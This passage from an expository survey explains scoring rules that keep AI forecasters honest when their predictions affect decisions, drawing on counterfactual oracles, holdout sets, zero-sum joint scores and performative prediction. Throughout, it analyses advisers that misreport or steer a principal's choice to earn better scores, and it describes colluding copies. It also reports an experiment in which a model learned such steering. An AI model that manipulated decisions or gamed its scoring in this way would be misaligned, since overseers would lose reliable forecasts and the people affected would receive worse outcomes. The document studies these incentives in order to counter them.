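Hiding the forecasts also makes the plan easier to carry out. A doctor who has read that B is worse will be reluctant to give it because of a random draw, but a doctor who hasn't read the forecast can choose what seems best. Among 1,000 patients, about 25 would get B instead of A, and about 6 fewer would recover. The hospital still needs results for both treatments, because it could never score a forecast for A if doctors never chose A on their own.

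The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Only one patient in 40 gives a scored result for A. Telling a report of 0.2 from a report of 0.5 takes about 45 such results per adviser, or 1,800 patients. If the hospital hid only one forecast in a thousand, it would take 90,000 patients. Rare hiding also weakens the incentive. With 5% hidden, lying about A lowers the adviser's score by only about 0.002 per patient on average, so an outside interest worth 0.003 for each use of B would outweigh it. The hospital could multiply the score by 20 to compensate, but this would bring back the large swings of the randomised scheme.

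### Forecasts for a world without the advice

An oracle of this kind describes what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. Each company earns between 0 and 25 if no forecast is published. If people see the forecast, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits using only episodes in which nobody saw its forecasts. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained too low. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, it predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

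Whether this matters depends on the question being asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want a warning about a future risk to prevent what it predicts. In the earlier Covid example, the bad outcome had probability 0.8 without an intervention and 0.25 with one, and no published forecast could be right. But the question of how likely the bad outcome is if nobody reads the forecast has a right answer, 0.8, which the authorities can use.

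As long as the forecast affects the patient only through the treatment, the hospital loses nothing by asking about each treatment separately. Treatment A's chance of success is 0.5 whether or not the doctor has read the forecast. But if the hospital asks only whether the patient will recover, the honest answer is 0.375, the average chance of recovery when doctors choose without advice.

People may also react to the missing answer. A doctor who usually receives a forecast might order more tests when none arrives, and the oracle's answer would take those tests into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn especially against putting the same question to a second oracle. The first would then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer, so its answer would no longer describe a world without advice. A hospital would find this hard to prevent when every doctor can consult several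 AI systems.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides the answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the oracle has to predict what would happen if they didn't, and there may be no real cases to check its predictions against.

### Patients without a score

Medical statisticians have arrived at a similar design because of a problem with their data, though no adviser in their setting has a motive to lie. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A new version of the score fitted to these women's records would underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and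 doctors using it could withhold aspirin from women who need it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Doctors treat these patients by the usual guidelines, and statisticians fit the next version of the score to these patients' outcomes. Women who had a score but received no aspirin can't replace this group, since doctors left them untreated partly because of their scores.

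A larger holdout set makes the next version of a risk score more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. Under simplifying assumptions, including a steady drift in the true risks, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss under the best holdout scheme grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has only four times the loss. If the score is never updated, or is updated on the treated patients, the loss grows at least in proportion to the population. Using published figures and synthetic data, they estimate that the best holdout size for 400,000 pregnancies over five years is about 10,300, or 2.6%. The best size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so smaller hospitals have to hold out a larger share. One with 4,000 pregnancies would have to hold out about a quarter of them.

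The score must not influence how holdout patients are treated. Doctors who have used it for years may have learned which kinds of patients get high risk scores, and may treat holdout patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors treat only holdout patients, where this is ethically acceptable. They also argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because the score's errors then affect the whole population. But they accept that in some settings no patient should go without a score, in which case everyone gets a less accurate one.

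## Scoring advisers against each other, or against estimated difficulty

The adviser gains from lying about A only because B's result is easier to predict. If the hospital could remove the p(1 − p) term from the adviser's expected Brier loss, only the adviser's error, (f − p)², would remain, and the adviser would gain nothing from a switch to B. The hospital could then keep grading the adviser on the real result of the treatment the patient received, without random draws, proxies or bonuses for recovery.

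The hospital doesn't know p, so it can't calculate the term directly. Hudson adds a second adviser who forecasts for the same patient, since whatever makes the patient hard to predict worsens both advisers' scores by the same amount. Boeken and colleagues use only one adviser and estimate the term from several patients who received the same forecast.

### Two advisers for one patient

Hudson's joint score, published in December 2024, gives each adviser its own accuracy score minus the average of the other advisers' scores. Suppose there are two advisers, who forecast f and g for the treatment that the doctor gives. Under the Brier score, the first adviser expects

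−[p(1 − p) + (f − p)²] + [p(1 − p) + (g − p)²] = (g − p)² − (f − p)².

The difficulty cancels out, so each adviser's score is its rival's squared error minus its own. The two scores always add up to zero.

The doctor also needs a rule for when the advisers disagree. Under Hudson's main rule, which is optimistic, the doctor believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and then gives the treatment that looks best. The table shows what the first adviser can expect if the second honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

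| Report for A | Report for B | Treatment given | Adviser's Brier score | Rival's Brier score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A | −0.340 | −0.250 | −0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.255 | −0.188 | −0.068 |

In the second row, the lie about A no longer changes the treatment, because the doctor believes the rival's 0.5. The hospital tests the false forecast, and the adviser loses 0.09. In the third row, the adviser gets B chosen, but B is easier for the rival to forecast too.

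Both advisers could also lie about A together. If both report 0.2, the doctor gives B and both score zero. Either adviser can do better by reporting 0.5 instead, which gets A chosen and earns 0.09 at the other's expense.

In the version of the paper published in 2025, Hudson adds an example from intensive care, where a type of patient dies 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A single adviser scored on accuracy does best by reporting a 90% risk of death without the care and a higher risk with it. The care then looks harmful, so the unit withholds it, and the adviser scores well for correctly forecasting a predictable death. If an honest rival reported the 20% risk with care, an optimistic unit would give the care, and the first adviser would lose 0.75², or about 0.56, for a false forecast of 95%.

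Even with the joint score, the label still depends on the action, because an adviser that gets B chosen halves the patient's chance of recovery. The joint score protects only the difference between the advisers' scores.

### Why the doctor ends up with the best treatment

Hudson's Theorem 2 applies to two or more advisers with a zero-sum joint score and an optimistic principal. In every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report, the principal takes the best action and every adviser gives the correct forecast for that action. The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities and that a fixed rule settles ties. The proof has four steps in the hospital example, where A is the best treatment at 0.5.

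1. In equilibrium, every adviser expects a score of zero. An honest adviser never expects less than zero, whichever treatment the doctor gives, because no rival's forecast can beat the true probability on average. So every adviser can secure at least zero. The scores add up to zero, so none can expect more.
2. Nobody forecasts more than 0.5 for any treatment. If somebody did, the doctor would give a treatment whose top forecast was above 0.5 and therefore too high. Any other adviser could forecast that treatment honestly without changing the decision, because the doctor would still believe the top forecast. The honest adviser would then expect a score above zero, which contradicts step 1.
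3. Nobody forecasts less than 0.5 for A. If somebody did, any other adviser could get A chosen by reporting 0.5 for it, since by step 2 no other treatment looks better than that. This adviser would expect to beat the one that underrated A, which again contradicts step 1.
4. Every adviser therefore reports exactly 0.5 for A and no more than 0.5 for anything else, and the doctor gives A.

Full honesty is one of these equilibria. Others include false forecasts for B, which the hospital never tests, but these earn nothing. The score is therefore quasi-strictly proper, although it is symmetric and the doctor never randomises. Othman and Sandholm proved that this combination is impossible with one adviser.

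### Averaging the forecasts

A doctor who hears 0.5 from one adviser and 0.2 from another may be unwilling to ignore the lower number. Ignoring it also wastes information when both advisers are honest but imperfect. Suppose each forecast is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. An optimistic doctor, who ignores the lower forecast, then gives B to 19% of patients, while a doctor who averages the two gives it to only 6%.

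Hudson's Theorem 3 allows averaging when there are exactly two advisers and the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, if the doctor prefers one treatment to another, mixing each with the same chance of some third treatment must not reverse the preference. Anyone who maximises an expected value satisfies the axiom.

With two advisers, each has enough influence on the doctor's choice to expose a misreport by the other. If the rival reports 0 for A and 0.25 for B, the first adviser can report 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The reports then average 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B, so the doctor gives A and the first adviser scores 0.25. The first adviser has to understate B to get this result, but in equilibrium neither adviser needs to understate a treatment.

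With more advisers, one adviser may have too little influence on the average to gain by changing its report. Suppose five advisers all report 0 for A and 0.25 for B. If one of them switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, both averages are 0.2. Even if the tie goes to A, a forecast of 1 is as far from the truth as a forecast of 0, so the adviser gains nothing by switching. All five therefore keep their reports, and the doctor keeps giving B.

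Hudson offers two solutions. If advisers can form coalitions, all but one of them can act together to expose a lie. Alternatively, the doctor can pick one adviser at random and follow that adviser's forecasts. Any of the five could then report 0.5 for A, with a one-in-five chance of getting A chosen and earning 0.25. In equilibrium, all the advisers favour the best treatment, so the patient receives it whichever adviser is picked.

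The hospital has much less freedom in choosing the score. In the published version, Hudson proves that a symmetric score can work for every consistent set of preferences only if it equals the adviser's own strictly proper score, minus the average of the others' scores, plus any amount that depends only on the others' reports. A hospital could use that last amount to pay human consultants a fixed fee, since they would otherwise expect to earn nothing for honest work. Payment by results isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Hudson concludes that AI systems are unlikely to acquire this incentive for honesty by accident, so developers would have to build the score in deliberately.

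### Searching a long list of options

The instruction "give treatment A" doesn't specify the dose. An adviser that forecasts the result of A in general might influence which dose the doctor picks, and could use that influence to make the outcome easier to predict. Hudson gives the example of choosing a restaurant for lunch without saying what to order. An adviser could predict that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which might lead the diner to order something cheap.

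More detailed options leave less room for this, but they can make the list very long. Hudson shows that the principal can search it by repeatedly dividing it in half. Each time, the advisers forecast what will happen if the search continues in each half, and the principal keeps the half with the better forecast. A list of 1,000 treatment plans takes about ten comparisons.

This works only if the advisers think ahead. In the last round, only two plans remain, and by Theorem 2 the doctor picks the better one. In the round before, the honest forecast for each pair is therefore the forecast for its better plan, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Hudson sets the optional extra part of the score to zero, so advisers expect a score of zero whichever half the doctor keeps and have no reason to influence the search.

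The number of comparisons can even stay constant as the list grows. The principal first asks one adviser to predict which plan the principal will choose, and scores that prediction separately with an ordinary proper score. The other advisers then compare the named plan with all the remaining plans as a group. If the prediction is right, one comparison is enough. This saves the doctor's time, but the advisers must still work out what the best of the other 999 plans would achieve. An error in that forecast could make the doctor choose the wrong plan.

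### Forecasts for treatments not given

A principal may also want honest forecasts for the actions it doesn't take. Hudson's example is a developer who trains an AI system to propose good actions but can try only one proposal in each situation. The developer would have to judge the others by their predicted results.

Rival advisers deter the most extreme lies about untaken actions. Suppose B works with probability 0.25 and is chosen only if an adviser forecasts more than 0.5 for it. To expose a rival's false forecast for B, an adviser must then forecast slightly more than 0.5, an error of about 0.25. Under the Brier score, this is worthwhile only if the rival's forecast is off by more than 0.25. Any forecast between 0 and 0.5 is therefore safe, and the threat of exposure doesn't deter understating B's chances. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasts near zero more heavily, so a forecast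 below about 0.08 would be worth exposing. The check is stricter when B is nearly as good as the chosen action. If B worked with probability 0.45, only forecasts between 0.4 and 0.5 would be safe under the Brier score.

Hudson shows that one unusual decision rule makes honesty strictly best for every action. The doctor gives a treatment the advisers disagree about, and gives the best-looking treatment only if they agree on everything. Any false forecast therefore risks being tested. In equilibrium the advisers agree, and the doctor gives A. But if two real advisers agree about A and their forecasts for B differ by 0.001, the doctor gives B, however bad it looks. Real advisers would nearly always disagree about something, so a doctor following this rule would often choose treatments without considering what is good for the patient.

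A more practical rule randomises only over acceptable treatments. Suppose the hospital gives the best-looking treatment 95% of the time and divides the other 5% among any others whose highest forecast is at least 0.2. It would sometimes give B but would never give a third treatment that works 1% of the time. Under such a rule, all equilibrium forecasts are honest for every treatment that might be given, and the hospital uses the same odds as if it knew the truth. Hudson's conditions for this result are mild. Raising a treatment's forecast must not remove it from the draw, lowering it must not remove any other treatment, and changing an excluded treatment's forecast must not affect the odds while that treatment stays excluded.

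A single adviser could avoid being tested on A by reporting 0.05 for it, which would get A excluded. With rival advisers and an optimistic doctor, A is excluded only if every adviser understates it, and any of them could raise its score by putting A back on the list. The hospital also doesn't have to divide scores by the chance of each treatment, because an adviser facing honest rivals can't gain from changing those chances. The drawback is that a forecast tested 5% of the time gets 5% of the weight. An adviser that reports 0 for B instead of 0.25 loses only 0.003 per patient on average.

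### Training models against each other

The experiments in the December 2024 paper use a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights sets the true probabilities. The principal has randomly generated preferences, believes the most favourable forecast for each action, and chooses an action at random, with a higher probability for actions that look better. The forecasting model learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its logarithmic score.

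Hudson ran this gradient through the principal's choice, so training rewarded the model for changing which action the principal took. The baseline model learned to steer the principal's choice. It became the most accurate model on the actions actually chosen, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's results stopped improving at about that point. False forecasts also reinforced themselves, because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the model gained by keeping the principal away from it.

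Hudson tested two versions of the zero-sum score. The "exact" version trains the model against a frozen copy of itself that makes identical forecasts. We can see why this works by writing out the expected joint score, which is the sum over all actions a of

Dₐ × (sₐ − rₐ),

where Dₐ is the chance that the principal takes action a, sₐ is the model's expected accuracy score for it and rₐ is the copy's. The gradient can improve this sum by changing the chances or by improving the forecasts. But the copy makes the same forecasts, so sₐ − rₐ is zero for every action and changing the chances has no effect. All that remains is the incentive to forecast accurately.

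The second version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Two passes through the same model then produce slightly different forecasts, and each pass trains against the other. This roughly tests what happens when advisers disagree. Both versions became more accurate on the chosen actions and across all actions, and the principal's results improved throughout training.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. The exact version reduced the steering about as much as cutting the gradient through the principal's choice, as expected from the formula. The dropout version worked faster and ended with higher accuracy and better results for the principal. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get the principal to choose a neglected action.

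The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, compared more than two forecasts, trained the model on historical data first or limited the principal to actions of above-median value. The error bars in the 2025 version show that both zero-sum methods beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in the first experiment. In the second, the dropout version did significantly better than cutting the gradient, but its advantage over the exact version wasn't significant.

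These experiments show that the score can cancel an incentive the experimenter put into the gradient. Ordinary training has no such gradient, so steering would have to arise in other ways. The main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they didn't test the deterministic choice that makes Theorem 2 remarkable. The 2025 version adds no harder setting, and Hudson names a more complex environment, ideally with real-world data, as the next step.

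### Advisers who know different things

Theorem 2 assumes that all advisers know the true probabilities. Otherwise, an adviser can gain by steering the doctor towards the treatment its rival misjudges most. Suppose the rival sincerely puts A at 0.4 and B at 0.45, while the first adviser knows the true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the first adviser is honest, the doctor gives A and the adviser scores 0.1², or 0.01. If it reports 0.3 for A, the doctor believes the rival's 0.4 for A and 0.45 for B, and gives B. The rival's error is larger for B, so the adviser scores 0.2², or 0.04.

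Hudson leaves this problem open but considers it less worrying when both advisers are part of the same model. The dropout experiments give that view some support, since the model didn't learn to steer even though its two forecasts differed slightly. Two separately developed systems could differ much more. In the earlier arrangement, one adviser recommends a treatment in return for a share of the results and another forecasts its effects. That arrangement doesn't require shared knowledge, but the hospital has to put a value on every result.

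Copies of one model have the same knowledge, but using them can undermine step 3 of the proof, where one adviser corrects the forecast for A while the others keep theirs. A model that identifies its rival as a copy may predict that any change in its own report will also appear in the copy's. Both score zero whether they both report 0.2 for A or both report 0.5, so by that prediction the model would score no better by being honest. Training against a frozen copy avoids this because each update treats the copy's forecast as fixed, but it doesn't settle how a more capable model would reason about its copy after training.

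Collusion has a similar effect. Colluding advisers can't raise their combined score, which is always zero, but they can lie together without lowering it. If both belong to the maker of B and gain even slightly from each use of B, they will do best by underrating A together. Adding one honest adviser would expose this lie, and that adviser would score 0.09 per patient on average.

An outside interest can cause trouble even without collusion. An optimistic doctor will give B if just one adviser reports 0.51 for it. Against an honest rival, that lie lowers the adviser's score by 0.068, so an adviser that gains 0.1 from each use of B will tell it. Averaging the reports makes the penalty much smaller. If the adviser reports 0 for A and 0.26 for B, the averages are 0.25 and 0.255. The doctor gives B, and the adviser loses only 0.0001, because its large lie is about A and the hospital never tests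 that claim. So averaging handles honest errors better but offers almost no protection against an adviser with a stake in the decision.

### Estimating the difficulty from repeated results

A hospital with only one adviser can try to measure the difficulty directly. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the adviser on an estimate of its divergence, which for the Brier score is (f − p)². They prove that any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) rewards forecasts that are correct for the actions taken. This holds even if the estimate varies widely between samples, as long as the adviser cares only about its average score. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it covers only scores that use one forecast and one result, and this method uses several results.

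Two patients are enough to show how it works. Suppose both receive the same forecast f and the same treatment, with results y₁ and y₂. The hospital multiplies the two errors:

(f − y₁) × (f − y₂).

The results are independent, so the average of this product is (f − p) × (f − p), which is exactly the divergence. The ordinary Brier loss multiplies one patient's error by itself, which is why it also includes the unpredictability of that patient's result. For two patients on A, the estimates are:

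| Patients who recover | Probability | Estimate for a forecast of 0.5 | Estimate for a forecast of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.09 |

The estimate is a loss, so lower is better. An individual estimate can be negative even though the true divergence can't be.

For larger groups, Boeken and colleagues use a formula that gives the same answer as averaging the product over every pair of patients. If n patients receive a treatment and a share p̂ of them recover, the estimate for that treatment is

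(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The hospital then weights each treatment's estimate by that treatment's share of the patients. Suppose ten patients receive the same pair of forecasts, three of the six on A recover, and one of the four on B recovers. For an honest adviser, the estimate is −0.25/5 = −0.05 for A and −0.1875/3 = −0.0625 for B, so the weighted total is −0.055. If the adviser had reported 0.2 for A, the estimate for A would have been 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, and the total would have been −0.001.

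The subtracted term is essential because even a perfect forecast will usually differ from the share of patients who recover in a small group. Without it, an honest adviser would lose 0.25/n on average if everyone received A and 0.1875/n if everyone received B, so it could again improve its score by steering patients toward B. For groups of ten, the gain would be about 0.006.

The correction needs at least two patients on each treatment the hospital gives, because with one patient it divides by zero. If only one patient receives B, the hospital can leave B out of that group's score. An honest adviser still expects a loss of zero, and no other adviser can expect to do better.

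Boeken and colleagues tested the estimate on simulated data from a hospital that, like the earlier one, sometimes chose treatments by coin toss. They compared correct forecasts with forecasts that were 0.2 too high for both treatments, using samples of 2 to 46 patients. The corrected estimate was unbiased, but the uncorrected one was biased in small samples. So was a version of the randomised scheme that divided scores by estimated treatment probabilities. Both biases shrank as the samples grew. Boeken and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate for numerical outcomes, such as days in hospital. It is based on the energy score, which compares distances between predicted and observed values.

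The method doesn't need much more data than the ordinary Brier score. If the hospital always gives A, distinguishing a forecast of 0.2 from one of 0.5, by the same standard as before, takes about 47 patients per group with this method and about 45 with the Brier score. The method also doesn't require the probability that the doctor would choose each treatment. The randomised scheme does, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether a principal that doesn't know those probabilities can estimate the scheme's score without bias.

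### Correct forecasts and bad treatments

The estimate removes the reward for steering but doesn't reward the adviser for getting the best treatment chosen. Under the max rule, an honest adviser expects a divergence of zero on A. An adviser that falsely reports 0.2 for A and correctly reports 0.25 for B gets B chosen and also expects zero, because only its forecast for B is tested. In the 2026 talk, Boeken and colleagues warn that a forecast can be correct for the action taken and still lead to a harmful action. Since both reports have the same expected score, even a tiny outside interest in B would be enough to make the adviser lie. Hudson's score gives a rival adviser a reason to expose the lie about A.

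How much this matters depends on the decision rule. The cautious doctor from earlier gives B only if the forecast for B is at least 0.4, so the adviser has to overstate B's chance by at least 0.15 to get it chosen, which adds at least 0.0225 to the adviser's expected penalty. An honest forecast for A adds no penalty, so every best report now leads to A and gives the correct forecast for it, whereas the ordinary Brier score favoured overstating B's chance.

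Random testing also breaks the tie. Suppose a doctor who otherwise follows the max rule ignores the forecasts one time in three and tosses a coin. After the lie about A, one patient in six still receives A, and the adviser loses 0.09/6, or 0.015, on average. Boeken and colleagues prove that when every action has some chance of being chosen, only forecasts that are correct about all the actions minimize the divergence. The hospital doesn't have to divide by the small probabilities, but a treatment that it rarely gives has little effect on the score.

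The harder requirement is to find patients who are alike. Suppose half of the hospital's patients would recover on A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that their records show which are which. If an adviser ignores the records and reports 0.5 for everyone, its forecasts will match the overall recovery rate on A. If the hospital groups patients by their forecasts, this adviser has a divergence of zero, the same as one that uses the records to report 0.8 or 0.2 for each patient. Their ordinary Brier scores would differ, averaging −0.25 for the first adviser and −0.16 for the second. Subtracting the apparent difficulty removes the first adviser's penalty for ignoring the records.

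Boeken and colleagues extend their theory to forecasts that depend on a patient's records. To use the formula for such forecasts, the hospital would need at least two patients with the same relevant records and the same treatment, which is unlikely if the records are detailed. Pairing patients who are merely similar would create a new incentive to lie. If the adviser overstated one patient's chance by 0.3 and understated the other's by 0.3, the product of the errors would average −0.09, which is a better score than the zero that honest forecasts would average.

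Hudson's score avoids this problem because both advisers forecast for the same patient. An adviser that reads the records would score 0.09 better per patient, on average, than one that reports 0.5 for everyone, even if no two patients were alike.

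## Accepting influence and aiming for self-consistent forecasts

A hospital can list its treatments and ask for a forecast about each one. A newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run can't do this, because thousands of savers read the number and each decides whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues study cases like this, where the only way to remove the advice's influence is to withhold the advice. They ask for a forecast that is accurate once people have read and reacted to it.

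In their notation, p is the published forecast and f(p) is the true probability of the event after publication. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p. In their bank-run example,

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. A forecast of 0.3 reassures savers, and the true chance falls to 0.25. A forecast of 0.8 alarms them, and the true chance rises to 0.82. An honest forecaster could publish 0.1, which would leave the bank fairly safe, or 0.9, which would leave it very likely to fail.

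At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, meaning that the true probability never jumps as the forecast changes. There is exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast always moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. The earlier Covid forecast had no fixed point because the authorities' response jumped at 0.5.

### The forecast with the best score

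Suppose the newspaper scores its AI adviser with the Brier score. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.09, and an honest 0.6 has −0.24. But the adviser scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is false, but it raises the true chance of a run to 0.946, which gives an expected score of −0.054.

A forecast with the best expected score, counting its own influence, is performatively optimal. It usually differs from a fixed point even when there is only one fixed point and nobody panics. Suppose that

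f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6).

Here, a is how much the true probability moves per unit change in the forecast. The only fixed point is 0.6, and an honest report of 0.6 always has an expected Brier score of −0.24.

| Influence a | Best-scoring report | True probability after that report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.575 | 0.6125 | −0.239 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | −0.239 |
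| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.200 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.100 |

When a is positive, the adviser exaggerates, because moving the true probability away from one half makes the outcome easier to predict. When a is negative, as with a traffic forecast that sends drivers elsewhere, the adviser understates the chance to push the true probability up. The adviser gains little when its influence is weak, improving its score by only about 0.001 at a = 0.25.

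We can find the size of the error by setting the derivative of the expected score to zero. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = a(p − ½).

So the adviser's error is zero only if it has no influence or if its best report happens to be one half. Oesterheld and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 2. If we draw f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. Choosing a different strictly proper score doesn't help, because for every such score and every possible fixed point between the extremes, they construct a world where that is the only fixed point and some false report scores better.

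### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no question and a smooth score, Oesterheld and colleagues' Theorem 3 limits the error of the best-scoring report to

L × |h′(p)| / h″(p).

L is the most the truth can move per unit change in the forecast. As before, h is an honest adviser's expected score, with slope h′ and curvature h″. The slope measures how much the adviser gains from making the outcome more predictable, and the curvature measures how much it loses by being wrong.

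Under the Brier score, the error is at most L times the distance between the report and one half, so it can't exceed L/2. Under the logarithmic score, it can't exceed about 0.22L. If the fixed point is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the best report under the logarithmic score is 0.82 and the true probability is 0.71. The error is 0.11, compared with 0.2 under the Brier score, partly because a false claim of certainty risks an infinite loss under the logarithmic score. When L is below 1, dividing these limits on the error by 1 − L gives the greatest possible distance between the best report and the fixed point.

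We can also use the formula to design a better score. If the slope h′ grows as exp(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so we can make the error as small as we like by choosing a large enough K (Theorem 5). But a large K also makes the penalty for misreporting very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 0.5, K has to be 50, and a small misreport is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the truth is near 2/3 as when it is near 1/2. To keep the error below 0.005, that factor has to be about 17 million.

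Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. No human expert would accept a contract that pays millions of dollars in one case and cents in the other, and a model trained on such a score might learn almost nothing about probabilities near one half.

Even a score of this kind gives the adviser a preference among fixed points. In the bank-run example, the exponential score above rewards the adviser most near 0.9, while its mirror image, which rises as the chance of a run falls, does so near 0.1. The newspaper could use the mirror image to favour the calmer outcome, but it would be telling the adviser which outcome it wants, as in payment by results. No strictly proper score makes 0.6 the best of the three fixed points, because the honest adviser's expected score is convex and so highest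 at one of the outer two.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. We can picture all the possible forecasts as points in a triangle and an honest adviser's expected score as the height of a surface above it. The adviser can move its forecast sideways, along a contour line where the height stays the same. Where the contour is nearly straight, a small sideways lie lowers the adviser's expected score very little. If the public's response to that lie moves the true probabilities uphill, the adviser gains more than it loses. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every proper score has a stretch of contour where this can happen.

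Their Theorem 7 shows that no score can guarantee a perfect forecast, but one much better than the Brier score might exist. When the influence is weak, the proof establishes an unavoidable worst-case error of only about 0.013L, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the truth. The corresponding limit for the Brier score with three outcomes is 0.82L.

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 questions with five outcomes each under the Brier score. For each question they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome the adviser might announce as certain. A less confident forecast produced a mixture of the five, weighted by the probabilities the adviser announced. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

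The best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the truth it produced and 0.152 away from the fixed point. An error of 0.1 could mean that one probability is 0.07 too high and another 0.07 too low. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. Errors were larger in worlds where the forecast had more influence, but they depended even more on how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities for all five outcomes. Forecasts in the simulated worlds had a lot of influence, with L averaging about 0.56, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how large a real adviser's errors would be.

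### Refitting to the outcomes the forecast produced

All these errors arise because the adviser chooses its forecast partly for the score it gains by changing the outcome. It could instead treat the outcomes as fixed when choosing. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework called performative prediction, for predictions that change the probability of what they predict. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it produced, no other forecast would have scored better. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for a given set of outcomes is the one that matches their true probabilities, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning those that match the probabilities they produce.

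The usual way to look for a self-consistent forecast is to publish a forecast, collect the outcomes, refit the forecast to them and repeat. With enough data, each new forecast is the true probability that the previous one produced. If the fixed point is 0.6 and a is 0.5, an adviser that starts with a forecast of 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625, halving its distance from 0.6 each time.

In this example, retraining converges from every starting point if a lies between −1 and 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the general condition, which has three parts:

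- The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters change (strong convexity).
- The gradient of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most β.
- A change in the parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε times as much, where ε is less than γ/β.

Retraining then converges to a unique stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. If any of the three conditions fails, the theorem gives no guarantee.

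The bank-run example satisfies the condition near 0.1 and 0.9 but not near 0.6. If the newspaper forecasts runs for a series of similar banks and starts at 0.59, retraining gradually lowers the forecast to 0.1. If it starts at 0.61, the forecast rises to 0.9. Which fixed point has the better score doesn't affect where the forecast ends up, because each refit uses the latest outcomes without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed them.

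Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained in this way could be safer, since its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal. Whether a training method has this property depends on what it differentiates. The gradient of the expected Brier score is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term moves the forecast towards the truth, and it disappears at a fixed point. The second, the steering term, rewards the adviser for moving the truth. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes uses only the first term, because it treats each outcome as a fixed number. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which tries different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, uses both terms if the forecasts influence the outcomes it trains on. Steering can also return when a developer trains on the first term alone but compares many training methods and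 keeps the one with the highest total score, because this selection favours methods that produce steering.

### When retraining does not settle

Public institutions often respond to a prediction by comparing it with a cutoff, which breaks the third condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. In Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff. In the Covid example, where any forecast above 0.5 triggered restrictions, retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0.8 and 0.25 forever.

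A stable point can be hard to find even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the influence reaches roughly the limit for retraining, finding a stable point is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which has no known efficient method. This difficulty arises in models with many parameters, but an adviser reporting a single probability could search the range from 0 to 1.

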